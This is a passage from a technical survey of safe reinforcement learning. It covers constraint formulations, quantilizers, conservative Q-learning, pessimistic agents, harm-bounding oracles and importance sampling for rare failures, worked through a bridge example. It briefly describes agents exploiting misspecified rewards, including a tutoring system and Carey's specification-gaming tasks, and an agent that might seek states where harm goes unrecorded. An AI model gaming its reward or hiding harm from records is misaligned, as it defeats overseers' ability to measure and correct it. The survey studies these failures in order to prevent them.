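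Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the quantile directly from samples, without assuming a shape for the distribution. When they required 95% of episodes to stay within the limit, their method achieved 93% to 95% in three similar tasks. QCPO achieved 94% to 97%, but with much lower returns (2.1 against 14.2 in the simplest task). Part of the gain comes from how they update the safety weight. Early in training, when the policy is far above the limit, the usual update raises the weight so much that the agent stays overcautious long afterwards. Their update raises the weight slowly and lowers it up to nine times faster. The slow rise may lead to more harm early on, while the policy is still unsafe.

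### Keeping up with a baseline

When a satisfactory policy is already in use, a learner may do worse than that policy while it experiments. Conservative exploration requires the learner not to fall behind this baseline by more than a set fraction. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes this approach from a constrained decision process, which restricts the optimal policy rather than the learning algorithm.

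*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applied such a rule to bandits, which are tasks where an action brings a reward but does not affect what the agent faces next. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a version that works when actions do have later effects. A comparison of actual rewards is impossible to guarantee, because even the best policy can be unlucky. Averaging over everything the learner might have done avoids this problem, but the learner has only one history from which to estimate the average. They settled on the expected returns of the policies that the learner actually used. With $V_b$ for the baseline's expected return and $\eta$ for the fraction, the condition after $k$ episodes is

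$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j} \ge (1-\eta)\,k\,V_b.$$

The learner meets this condition by first building up a surplus over the required return. Suppose the baseline in the bridge example is the road, worth 6, and $\eta$ is 0.1. Each episode on the road is then 0.6 above the required 5.4. A learner that knows nothing about the bridge has to allow for a return of −10, which is 15.4 below the requirement, so it can first try the bridge after 26 episodes on the road. Once it has learned that a crossing is worth 6.2 on average, it can cross every time, even though 19% of crossings end in the river, because the condition depends only on expected returns.

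Building the reserve is harder when the task does not restart in episodes. An experiment can leave the agent in a state where even the baseline performs badly, so returning to the baseline may not rebuild the reserve straight away. For such tasks, Garcelon and colleagues assume that every policy eventually visits every state, which rules out irreversible mistakes.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the policy in every single episode to have an expected return above the threshold, so that saving no longer helps. Their algorithm, StepMix, blends the baseline with a more adventurous policy. At the fork, a learner that still has to allow for −10 could take the bridge with a probability of at most 0.0375, since

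$$0.9625 \times 6 + 0.0375 \times (-10) = 5.4.$$

The leading term of the algorithm's regret is the same as without a constraint. The constraint adds a term that hardly grows with the number of episodes but quadruples when the designer halves the tolerated loss. The paper argues that a guarantee for each episode could keep a robot from being damaged while it learns to walk. But the constraint only limits the policy's expected return, so the robot can still fall in any one episode.

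The phrase "with high probability" therefore has two meanings in this literature. In a quantile constraint, it means that a large share of episodes stay within the limit. In conservative exploration, it means that the learner's estimates are very likely to be good enough for the guarantee to hold throughout learning, and the guarantee still applies only to an average.

### Every round of every episode

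Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, remove both the average and the probability. After every round $h$ of every episode, the cost so far must satisfy

$$J_h \le (1+\lambda)\,J_h^{\dagger} + hb,$$

where $J_h^{\dagger}$ is the cost that a prior policy, already known to be reliable, would have built up under the same random events. The designer chooses the allowances $\lambda$ and $b$.

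The agent cannot observe $J_h^{\dagger}$ because it is not following the prior policy. The algorithm calculates how far the agent's actions may differ from the prior policy's without any risk of breaking the limit later. If the learned policy proposes an action outside this range, the algorithm substitutes the nearest one inside it. Staying close to the prior policy early in an episode lets the agent deviate more later.

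The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- a small change in the state or action causes only a limited change in the cost and the next state, and the agent knows these limits;
- the agent knows a lower bound on the cost of each round, which may be zero;
- the prior policy responds smoothly to changes in the state, and the agent knows a bound on how far a disturbance can spread under it.

Overestimating how strongly the system reacts keeps the guarantee valid but leaves the agent less freedom. The assumptions suit cooling a data centre, where temperature responds gradually to the controls, better than crossing a bridge, where a single slip can drastically change the outcome. The constraint can also rule out the best policy, and further training cannot recover the lost reward. In an experiment on scheduling computing work to reduce carbon emissions, the method never violated the constraint,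 whereas ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning did.

The different kinds of limit lead to different decisions on the bridge.

| What the limit covers | Example | Crossing | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | 0.2 falls | allowed | a cost signal |
| Share of bad episodes | a fall in at most 10% | forbidden | a cost signal and enough episodes to estimate the tail |
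| Expected cost at each step | 0.05 falls | forbidden | a cost signal and a safe policy from the starting state |
| Expected return against a baseline | at least 5.4 | allowed | a baseline policy, or data from one |
| Actual cost at every round | 0.05 per round more than the road | forbidden | a cost signal, a prior policy and known limits on how the system reacts |

All limits on cost cover only the harm that the cost signal records. They also need a safe action to be available when the agent has to choose. On the first half of the bridge, both walking and jumping break the limit of 0.05 per step, so the constraint can protect the agent only at the fork. A method that plans with a model also needs that model to be accurate. If the agent estimates the chance of a slip at 0.04 when it is actually 0.1, it will wrongly treat crossing as within the limit and cross.

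### Harm during training

A policy that satisfies its constraint after training may have broken it thousands of times while learning. Yang, Simão and colleagues accept that an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot strictly meet a constraint while it explores. They measure the harm during training as total cost divided by the number of steps so far, and this rate was lower for the more cautious versions of WCSAC.

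*MC-CPO* (2026) shows why the number of violations matters, using a simulated tutoring system that can exploit its reward. Without a constraint, the system achieved a return of 0.999 but violated the rules in nearly every training episode. Filtering its actions only at evaluation did not change training. When the constraint was active during learning, violations stayed near zero after an initial period, and the return settled at 0.600.

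Theoretical papers bound the total violation in different ways. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* permits violations during exploration and adds them up without letting safe steps offset them. The sum grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so violations become rarer but may never stop. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a learner that starts with an estimation phase, which may be unsafe. With high probability every later policy is safe, so the total violation does not depend on how long the learner continues. Such a bound is useful if each violation does little harm, but a robot that a single violation can destroy may not survive the estimation phase.

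According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that make the finished agent safe in every state often need little prior knowledge, but safety during training usually requires strong assumptions, such as known dynamics, stable dynamics, or a controller that is already safe. The paper reports safety during training in systems with more state and action dimensions than earlier methods of this kind could handle.

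## Pessimism and closeness to trusted behaviour

A designer can try to limit harm that no cost signal records by keeping the agent close to a trusted policy, such as the choices of an experienced operator. The designer assumes that the trusted policy's expected harm is acceptable, including harm that nobody has listed. An agent that stays close to that policy should do little more harm than it does. Other methods lead to similar behaviour by assuming the worst about anything the data leave uncertain.

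### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced her work in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether this causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the trusted policy's choices, and picks one at random. At $q = 1$ it imitates the trusted policy. As $q$ approaches zero, its choice approaches the best action that the trusted policy ever takes.

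Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the trusted policy takes action $a$, and $Q_q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions above the cutoff get $D(a)/q$, those below it get zero, and an action exactly at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, which is never more than $D(a)/q$. Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be an unknown cost whose expectation under the trusted policy is at most 1. Then

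$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}.$$

Nobody has to know the cost. With $q = 0.1$, if the trusted policy takes an action once in 1,000 steps, the resulting policy takes it at most once in 100.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility. Suppose a rule takes some action $a$ more than $1/q$ times as often as the trusted policy does. If the cost is $c(a) = 1/D(a)$ for that action and zero for all others, the expected cost is 1 under the trusted policy and more than $1/q$ under the rule, which violates the guarantee. Any rule with the guarantee must therefore take each action $a$ with probability at most $D(a)/q$, and it maximizes expected utility within that limit by giving the best actions their maximum probability.

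Picking the best of $N$ samples from the trusted policy gives a similar guarantee. The agent can only choose an action that is among the samples, so no action becomes more than $N$ times as likely as under the trusted policy. A penalty on the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, gives a weaker guarantee. An agent can raise an action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, a factor of 10,000, at a KL divergence of only 0.08.

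### When a quantilizer beats imitation

Suppose that trusted agents cross the bridge in one episode out of ten and otherwise take the road, and that each crossing does 10 units of harm that the reward omits, perhaps by wearing out the ropes. The trusted policy's expected hidden harm is then 1 unit per episode.

| q | Chance of crossing | Expected return | Hidden harm | Return minus hidden harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
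| 1 | 0.1 | 6.02 | 1 | 5.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.04 | 2 | 4.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.2 | 10 | −3.8 |

The hidden harm equals the bound of $1/q$ in every row. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so it incurs nine more units of harm for a gain of 0.18 in return. *When to use quantilization* concludes that imitation is best when utility is nearly flat, and that quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions are much better than the rest.

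For instance, let the utility of the trusted policy's actions range evenly from 0 to 100, and let its expected hidden harm be $k$. The quantilizer is then guaranteed an average of at least

$$100 - 50q - \frac{k}{q}.$$

With $k = 1$, the best $q$ is about 0.14, which guarantees 86, while imitation guarantees 49. If $k$ is 50 or more, imitation is best.

The bound also requires that no action's hidden effects do more good than harm, because hidden benefits could otherwise offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose a tenth of the trusted policy's actions each do 1,000 units of hidden good and another tenth each do 1,000 units of hidden harm. The effects cancel on average, but a 0.1-quantilizer might select exactly the harmful tenth. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation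 has any guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, never from anything in between.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from the real aim. A car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. A one-legged robot had to move forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. A pinball player was rewarded for its score, but the designer did not want it to trap the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the stated reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

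The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the best-scoring share of human runs. They beat the reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks. In the robot task, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did much better than a network that copied all the runs, while those with larger $q$ did about the same as that network. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the network that copied all the runs.

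The guarantee requires that hidden effects are never good. Only pinball meets this condition, so the guarantee does not explain the success with the robot. The guarantee also applies to the exact distribution, which a network only approximates. The pinball data are limited too, since the best 1% of the 380 recorded games is about four games.

### Repeated decisions

The bound covers a single decision. Suppose an operator opens a valve with probability 0.1 each minute, independently of other minutes, and a room floods if the valve is open for ten minutes in a row. The operator causes a flood in a given ten-minute period with probability $10^{-10}$. If opening the valve has the highest expected utility, an agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer every minute always opens it and floods the room. Each step multiplies the probability of opening the valve by ten, and over $T$ steps the factor for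 the whole sequence can grow to $(1/q)^T$.

One remedy is to quantilize whole plans instead of single actions, which restores the bound of $1/q$ for any cost on complete histories. However, the agent then has to divide the factor of $1/q$ among all the steps, so on a long task it can barely depart from the trusted policy. If $1/q$ is 10, it can raise the probabilities by an average factor of 1.26 per step over ten steps, but only 1.0023 per step over 1,000.

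The other remedy is to assume that the total cost is a sum of separate costs for each decision. The factor then stays at $1/q$ for a series of independent decisions of any length. This assumption leaves out harm that decisions cause only in combination, as in the flood, where no single opening of the valve did any harm.

### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy extended the idea to Markov decision processes. Her version replaces the arbitrary cost on histories with an unknown penalty $P(s)$ for being in each state, which the designer subtracts from the reward. The trusted policy's expected penalty is at most 1. Let $z_\pi(s)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and $z_D(s)$ the trusted policy's share. The worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately, so the agent maximises

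$$E_{s \sim z_\pi}[R(s)] - \eta \max_s \frac{z_\pi(s)}{z_D(s)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the unknown penalty. A policy that does this is called quantilal.

Kosoy proved that there is always a quantilal policy that is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and the time. With the usual discounting by a constant factor, it need not depend on the time either. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose actions at random.

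The policy can also be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) does this with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with linear constraints. Its variables are the shares of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints keep these shares consistent with the transition probabilities, set them to zero in states that the trusted policy never visits, and include one inequality for each state that the penalty might fall on. The probability of taking an action in a state is the action's share divided by the total share for that state. The program needs the transition probabilities, so it is a method for planning rather than learning.

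The bridge can illustrate the objective if we count expected visits per episode instead of shares of time. The trusted agents cross one time in ten, so an agent that crosses with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least 0.1, visits the bridge $10p$ times as often as they do. Increasing $p$ by some amount adds 0.2 times that amount to the return and $10\eta$ times that amount to the penalty. The agent therefore always crosses if $\eta$ is below 0.02, and crosses one time in ten if $\eta$ is above 0.02. Unlike with a simple quantilizer, the choice depends on how the size of the gain compares with the possible harm.

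Whether this protects the room with the valve depends on how the designer describes the states. If the state includes the water level, the trusted policy almost never reaches a state where the room is flooded, and a quantilal agent avoids such states too. If the state records only whether the valve is open, the penalty cannot account for the harm of leaving it open for ten minutes in a row.

### Conservative Q-learning

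Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded data without letting it act. Taking the maximum favours overestimated actions, as it does in the value gap, and an agent that cannot try these actions never discovers the mistake. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training loss. In one version the loss is

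$$w\,E_s\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a b(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}E\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big].$$

Here $b(a\mid s)$ is the share of recorded choices in state $s$ that were $a$, $y$ is the backed-up value, and $w$ is the weight of the new term. The logarithm is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so reducing it pushes the highest values down. The part after it pushes the values of recorded actions back up. The last term is the ordinary training error.

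To estimate the value of a fixed policy $\pi$, one replaces the logarithm with the average of $Q$ under $\pi$. If the model fits perfectly, the estimate becomes

$$\hat Q(s,a) = y - w\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Averaged over the policy's own actions, each step lowers the value by

$$w\sum_a \frac{(\pi(a\mid s) - b(a\mid s))^2}{b(a\mid s)},$$

which is zero only if the policy behaves exactly like the recorded agents.

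Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value of the policy is then at most its true value in every state in the data. The proof requires the weight $w$ to be large enough to outweigh sampling error, though a smaller weight suffices as the data grow. The recorded agents must also have had some chance of taking every action. The basic proof assumes a separate value for every state and action, but Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear models and to a theoretical approximation of neural networks. The bound applies to the average value over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. Without the part that raises the values of recorded actions, every action's estimate is a lower bound, but much lower than necessary.

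In the bridge example, suppose the recorded agents took the road 90% of the time and always walked when they crossed. With $w = 0.1$, the policy that always crosses gets an estimated value of 6.2 − 0.1 × 9 = 5.3, and the policy that always takes the road gets 5.99, so the agent takes the road. If the recorded agents had crossed 90% of the time instead, crossing would get 6.19 and the road 5.1, so the agent would cross. The method is conservative in that it favours familiar actions, whether or not they are safe.

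This also affects the value gap. In the data where the road is common, evaluating the policy that always crosses gives the bridge an action value of 5.3 and the road 6.1. The gap at the fork rises from 0.2 to 0.8 without any new evidence of danger. The formula raises the values of recorded actions relative to those of the evaluated policy's actions, so the gap widens whenever the recorded actions were already better. It can also shrink, as it does here at $w = 0.02$, where both actions have a value of 6.02. A program that treats the gap as a sign of danger could therefore flag states merely because some actions in them are rare. This last point is inferred from the formula, not from an experiment.

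In the original tests, conservative Q-learning often reached two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. It was also the only method to beat plain imitation on several datasets collected from people. The tests compared it only with methods available in 2020. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported that conservative Q-learning performed worse on two simulated robots as the share of random behaviour in the data rose. This may be because the formula lowers a good policy's value more when the data are more random. Suppose there are ten actions and a good policy always picks one of them. If the data are entirely random, each step lowers that policy's value by $9w$. If half the data come from the good policy and the rest are random, the reduction is only about $0.82w$.

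### Pessimism about models

A robust decision process plans for the worst model in a set that the designer specifies. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent, from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), builds the set itself from the world models it finds most probable given its experience. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable of these models. A single parameter sets how many models it considers.

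The aim is to avoid harmful events that the designers have not thought of. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that fits every observation so far and predicts no reward at all after the event. An agent that includes this model in its set has a strong reason not to cause the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an unprecedented event. The proof needs an assumption about the agent's class of models, because a model that predicts disaster must be simple enough for the agent to include it in its set.

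If nobody has ever crossed the bridge, such an agent takes the road. It would be just as reluctant to use a new, safer bridge, because it responds only to a lack of precedent. Being able to defer to a mentor partly makes up for this. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while deferring less and less. But once a mentor has crossed the bridge, crossing has a precedent and the guarantee no longer covers it. The agent is a theoretical ideal that nobody could run exactly.

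### A harm bound for each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism to one proposed action at a time. A separate system estimates an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The paper compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote fails if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Following whichever member predicts the most harm is safe, but it lets a member with an implausible theory block any action.

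Their solution weighs each prediction by its plausibility. Let $P(\tau\mid \text{data})$ be the probability of theory $\tau$ given the data, and $h_\tau$ the probability of harm that it predicts for the action. The system selects the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product

$$P(\tau \mid \text{data})\; h_\tau$$

and uses $h_{\tilde\tau}$ as the bound. Suppose there are three theories about the bridge.

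| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted risk of crossing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| The bridge is slippery | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.017 |
| The bridge is rotten | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The average predicted risk is 3.5%, but the bound is 19%, so a system with a limit of 10% blocks the crossing.

The proof is short. If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, the choice of $\tilde\tau$ ensures that

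$$P(\tilde\tau\mid \text{data})\,h_{\tilde\tau} \ge P(\tau^*\mid \text{data})\,h_{\tau^*}.$$

With enough independent observations, the true theory becomes the most probable one. Then $P(\tilde\tau\mid \text{data})$ is no larger than $P(\tau^*\mid \text{data})$, so $h_{\tilde\tau}$ must be at least $h_{\tau^*}$. Before that point the bound can be wrong, and if the bridge is rotten, 19% is far too low. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, and it requires the true theory to start on the list with a probability above zero.

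An agent's observations are usually not independent, since its actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues also cover this case, in which the bound holds only with some probability and a more reliable bound is generally looser. Under Bayesian updating, the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its initial value is at most $\delta$. A system can discard every theory below that level and use the highest risk among the rest as its bound. Suppose the true theory started with a probability of at least 0.1. At $\delta = 0.05$, the cutoff is 0.005, so the rotten theory stays in and the bound is 90%. At $\delta = 0.2$, the cutoff is 0.02 and the bound falls to 19%, but it may fail up to one time in five.

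Someone still has to supply data about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They also point out that an agent could try to reach states where harm occurs but goes unrecorded. The limit applies to single actions, so the risk still builds up over many actions.

### When the trusted policy is unsafe

A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the trusted policy. If that policy causes a catastrophe in one episode out of 1,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that picks one plan per episode may cause one in 100. If the trusted policy causes one in ten, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Reducing $q$ makes the agent more useful and loosens the bound at the same rate. Conservative Q-learning favours whatever the recorded agents did, and the pessimistic agent can find precedents for reckless actions if its mentor took them. The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues uses an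 absolute limit instead, so it can block crossings even if people have often crossed before. But if it blocks every action, the agent does nothing, which is not always safe.

A trusted policy can still exclude some strange strategies. MIRI discusses the worry that an agent content with a good result might build another agent that maximises without restraint, because that is an effective way to get one. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the trusted policy almost never would. If the trusted policy does it once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most once in 100,000.

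*When to use quantilization* lists the conditions a task must meet for the method to be worthwhile. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough, and better actions must bring a substantial gain. The reward or the demonstrations must convey everything important. The agent must also not reduce the frequency of very large benefits that nobody has recorded. According to the essay, these conditions probably do not hold for a fully autonomous agent with wide-ranging effects, for which only imitation is safe in theory.

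A designer also needs evidence that the trusted policy is safe. With $q = 0.1$, the trusted policy's own risk must be below one in 100,000 episodes to keep the risk of catastrophe below one in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence from its record alone takes about 300,000 episodes without a catastrophe.

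## Searching for rare failures of a trained agent

A long record without a failure is the most direct evidence that a policy is safe, but showing that failures are rare takes many runs. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent runs, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/n$. Showing with that confidence that a policy fails at most once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure.

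The policy's failure rate also has to be well below the claimed rate for it to pass such a test reliably. A policy with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million runs without a failure, and a policy with a tenth of that rate still has a 26% chance of failing at least once.

Measuring the failure probability takes more runs than bounding it. With $n$ runs and a failure probability of $p$, the relative error of a plain average is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. For a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that about ten million runs are needed.

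Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found that testing an agent could take more episodes than training it. Their typical simulated humanoid trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then fell once every 110,000. An evaluation of 10,000 episodes would see no falls 91% of the time, and it takes about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Learning from weaker agents

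Uesato and colleagues test the agent where it is most likely to fail. They train a predictor, $f(x)$, to estimate the probability that the agent fails from starting condition $x$. The final agent fails too rarely to supply the training data, so they use records of earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. These records already exist, so this step needs no new runs. The predictor also takes as input the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

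The method assumes that weaker agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the failure probability is a product $g(x)\,h(\text{agent})$, where $g$ describes how hard the start $x$ is and $h$ describes how fragile the agent is. The predictor can learn $g$ from the weak agents' many failures. An error in $h$ multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of the starts.

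To find a failure, the program draws a batch of starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with a new batch until the agent fails. New batches keep the search from getting stuck on a harmless start that the predictor wrongly rates as risky. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest search would run the agent repeatedly from the single riskiest start.

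The experiments used two simulated tasks. In the first, a car drove round a randomly shaped track, and any collision with a wall was a failure. In the second, a humanoid started in a random upright pose and had to stay standing. One baseline chose starting conditions at random. Another replayed the starting conditions that had led to failures during training, most recent first. The table gives the median, over five agents, of the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure.

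| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replayed training failures | no better than random | 10,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction against random starts | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The savings in computing time were smaller because the predictor needs training. With that training included, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. On a physical robot, where each episode is expensive, the number of episodes matters more than computing time.

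### From a failure to a failure rate

Finding a failure in 33 episodes doesn't mean that the agent fails once in 33, because the search picked the starts. Importance sampling corrects for such a choice. If $P(x)$ is the probability of start $x$ in normal use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, each failure counts with weight $P(x)/Q(x)$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,C_i,$$

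where $C_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as $Q$ gives some probability to every start from which the agent can fail.

Suppose the bridge is dangerous only when it is icy, which happens on one day in 10,000, and the agent falls in 19% of icy crossings. The overall failure probability is then 0.000019, and measuring it to within 10% by plain testing takes about 5.3 million crossings. A tester could instead run half the tests on ice and draw the other half from ordinary days. The agent would then fall in about 95 of 1,000 crossings. Weighting each fall by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, corrects for the extra tests on ice and again gives an estimate of 0.000019, with an error of about 10%.

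Uesato and colleagues show that the variance is smallest when $Q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}$, where $f_*(x)$ is the true probability that the agent fails from start $x$. Among starts equally likely under $P$, one from which the agent fails one time in 100 is therefore sampled a tenth as often as one from which it always fails. To sample this way, their program draws a start from $P$ and accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$.

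The predictor helped much less with estimating the failure rate than with finding a failure. To estimate the rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, the method needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, which is about 14 and 34 times fewer. An estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails, whereas a search can stop at the first failure.

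Choosing the safer of two agents requires only ranking their failure rates correctly, but this can still take many runs. If one agent fails once in 100,000 runs and the other twice, plain testing needs roughly 800,000 runs of each for a 95% chance of ranking them correctly. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. In plain testing, 36 of them never failed, so they could not be ranked against each other. Choosing by the predictor-based estimates gave a version that was over three times more reliable than the one chosen by plain testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the latest version was not a good default.

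### Disturbances at every step

Uesato and colleagues vary only the start of an episode. A gust of wind or a sensor error can strike at any step, and the tester then has to choose a whole sequence of disturbances. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a network that chooses the distribution of each disturbance according to the current state. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at its steps:

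$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d(x_t\mid s_t)}{q(x_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $d$ is the distribution of disturbances in normal operation, and $q$ is the one used in the test. If the test makes each of 200 disturbances 10% more likely, the whole sequence becomes about 190 million times more likely. Weights can therefore differ enormously between runs, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

Most early runs are safe, so there are few failures to learn from. Delecki and colleagues therefore give partial credit to runs that come close to failing. They tested the method on four simulated systems with 50,000 runs per estimate, repeated ten times. In these tests, the cross-entropy method, a standard alternative, learned a single distribution of disturbances for all states. The last three columns give the average relative error, ignoring its sign.

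| System | Failure probability | Plain testing | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The true values are estimated from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, about 200 of these runs failed, so the reference value has an error of about 7%. The 6% error in the table is within that margin, so the comparison can't show any better accuracy.

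Subset simulation also uses near misses. It splits a rare event into nested, less rare ones, such as coming within 10 metres of a car, then within 5, and finally hitting it. If there are five stages, and each has a probability of 0.1 once the previous one has been reached, the rare event has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the runs were independent, about 22,500 of them would measure this to within 10%, compared with ten million without the stages. In practice, the runs at each stage are variations of earlier ones, so more are needed. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, already use such techniques but find them hard to apply when scenarios have many variables.

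Both approaches need a measure of how close a run came to failing. Uesato and colleagues had only a record of whether the agent failed, so they turned to weaker agents. A different problem arises when the randomness lies in the model's own outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, and the next section covers it.

### Failures that the test misses

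Suppose that the bridge is also foggy on one day in 10,000, and that the agent falls in 19% of foggy crossings. The true failure probability doubles to 0.000038. A tester who knows only about ice still runs half the crossings on ice and half on ordinary days. In about 99 out of 100 tests of 1,000 crossings each, the agent never falls in fog, and the estimate stays near 0.000019. In the remaining test, a single fall in fog has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.002, roughly fifty times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly every one is about half the true value and has a misleadingly small margin of error.

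The cross-entropy method learned to push the pendulum over in one direction only, and its estimates were 54% too low on average. The ten repetitions agreed closely, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) calls this problem "undiagnosed under-estimation" and offers a method with a guarantee against it, assuming, roughly, that making a disturbance larger never turns a failure into a success.

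Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be too low if the predictor underestimates the risk of some starting states. They say predictors trained on weaker agents usually overestimate risk, and their humanoid predictor assigns higher risk to unfamiliar poses. They also suggest running plain tests alongside, which at most doubles the testing, and using the plain estimate if it includes several failures. This protects against a predictor that makes the search less effective than plain testing, but not against missing a type of failure that is too rare for the plain tests to find.

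Drawing a fixed share of the tests from normal conditions limits the weights. With a share of one half, no weight exceeds 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to derive a bound on the failure probability from a finite number of simulations. Importance sampling still saves tests only to the extent that the tester can trust the predictor. If the predictor completely misses a type of failure, only the half of the tests drawn from normal conditions helps to detect it. Showing that such a failure has a probability below one in a million then takes about six million tests, twice as many as plain testing.

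Weaker agents, simulators and other stand-ins can also fail in different ways from the real system. One of the humanoids in Uesato and colleagues' study no longer failed from any of the starts where it had failed in training, but it still failed from others. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a limited number of tests on the target system to correct the stand-in's predictions. The method gives the stand-in's results more weight in regions of scenarios where they track the target's more closely. To find varied failures, it also favours scenarios unlike those already tested. In driving, manipulation and walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives with the same number of tests on the target. It doesn't estimate how often failures occur.

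Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution $P$ that the tester assumed. If the tester assumed that ice forms on one day in 10,000 but it forms on one in 1,000, the failure probability from ice is ten times the estimate, and further tests of the agent cannot reveal this. The tester can at least keep the results for each condition separate. Then a failure rate of 19% on ice remains valid when better weather records become available, and the tester only has to update the probability of each condition.

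### Adaptive stress testing

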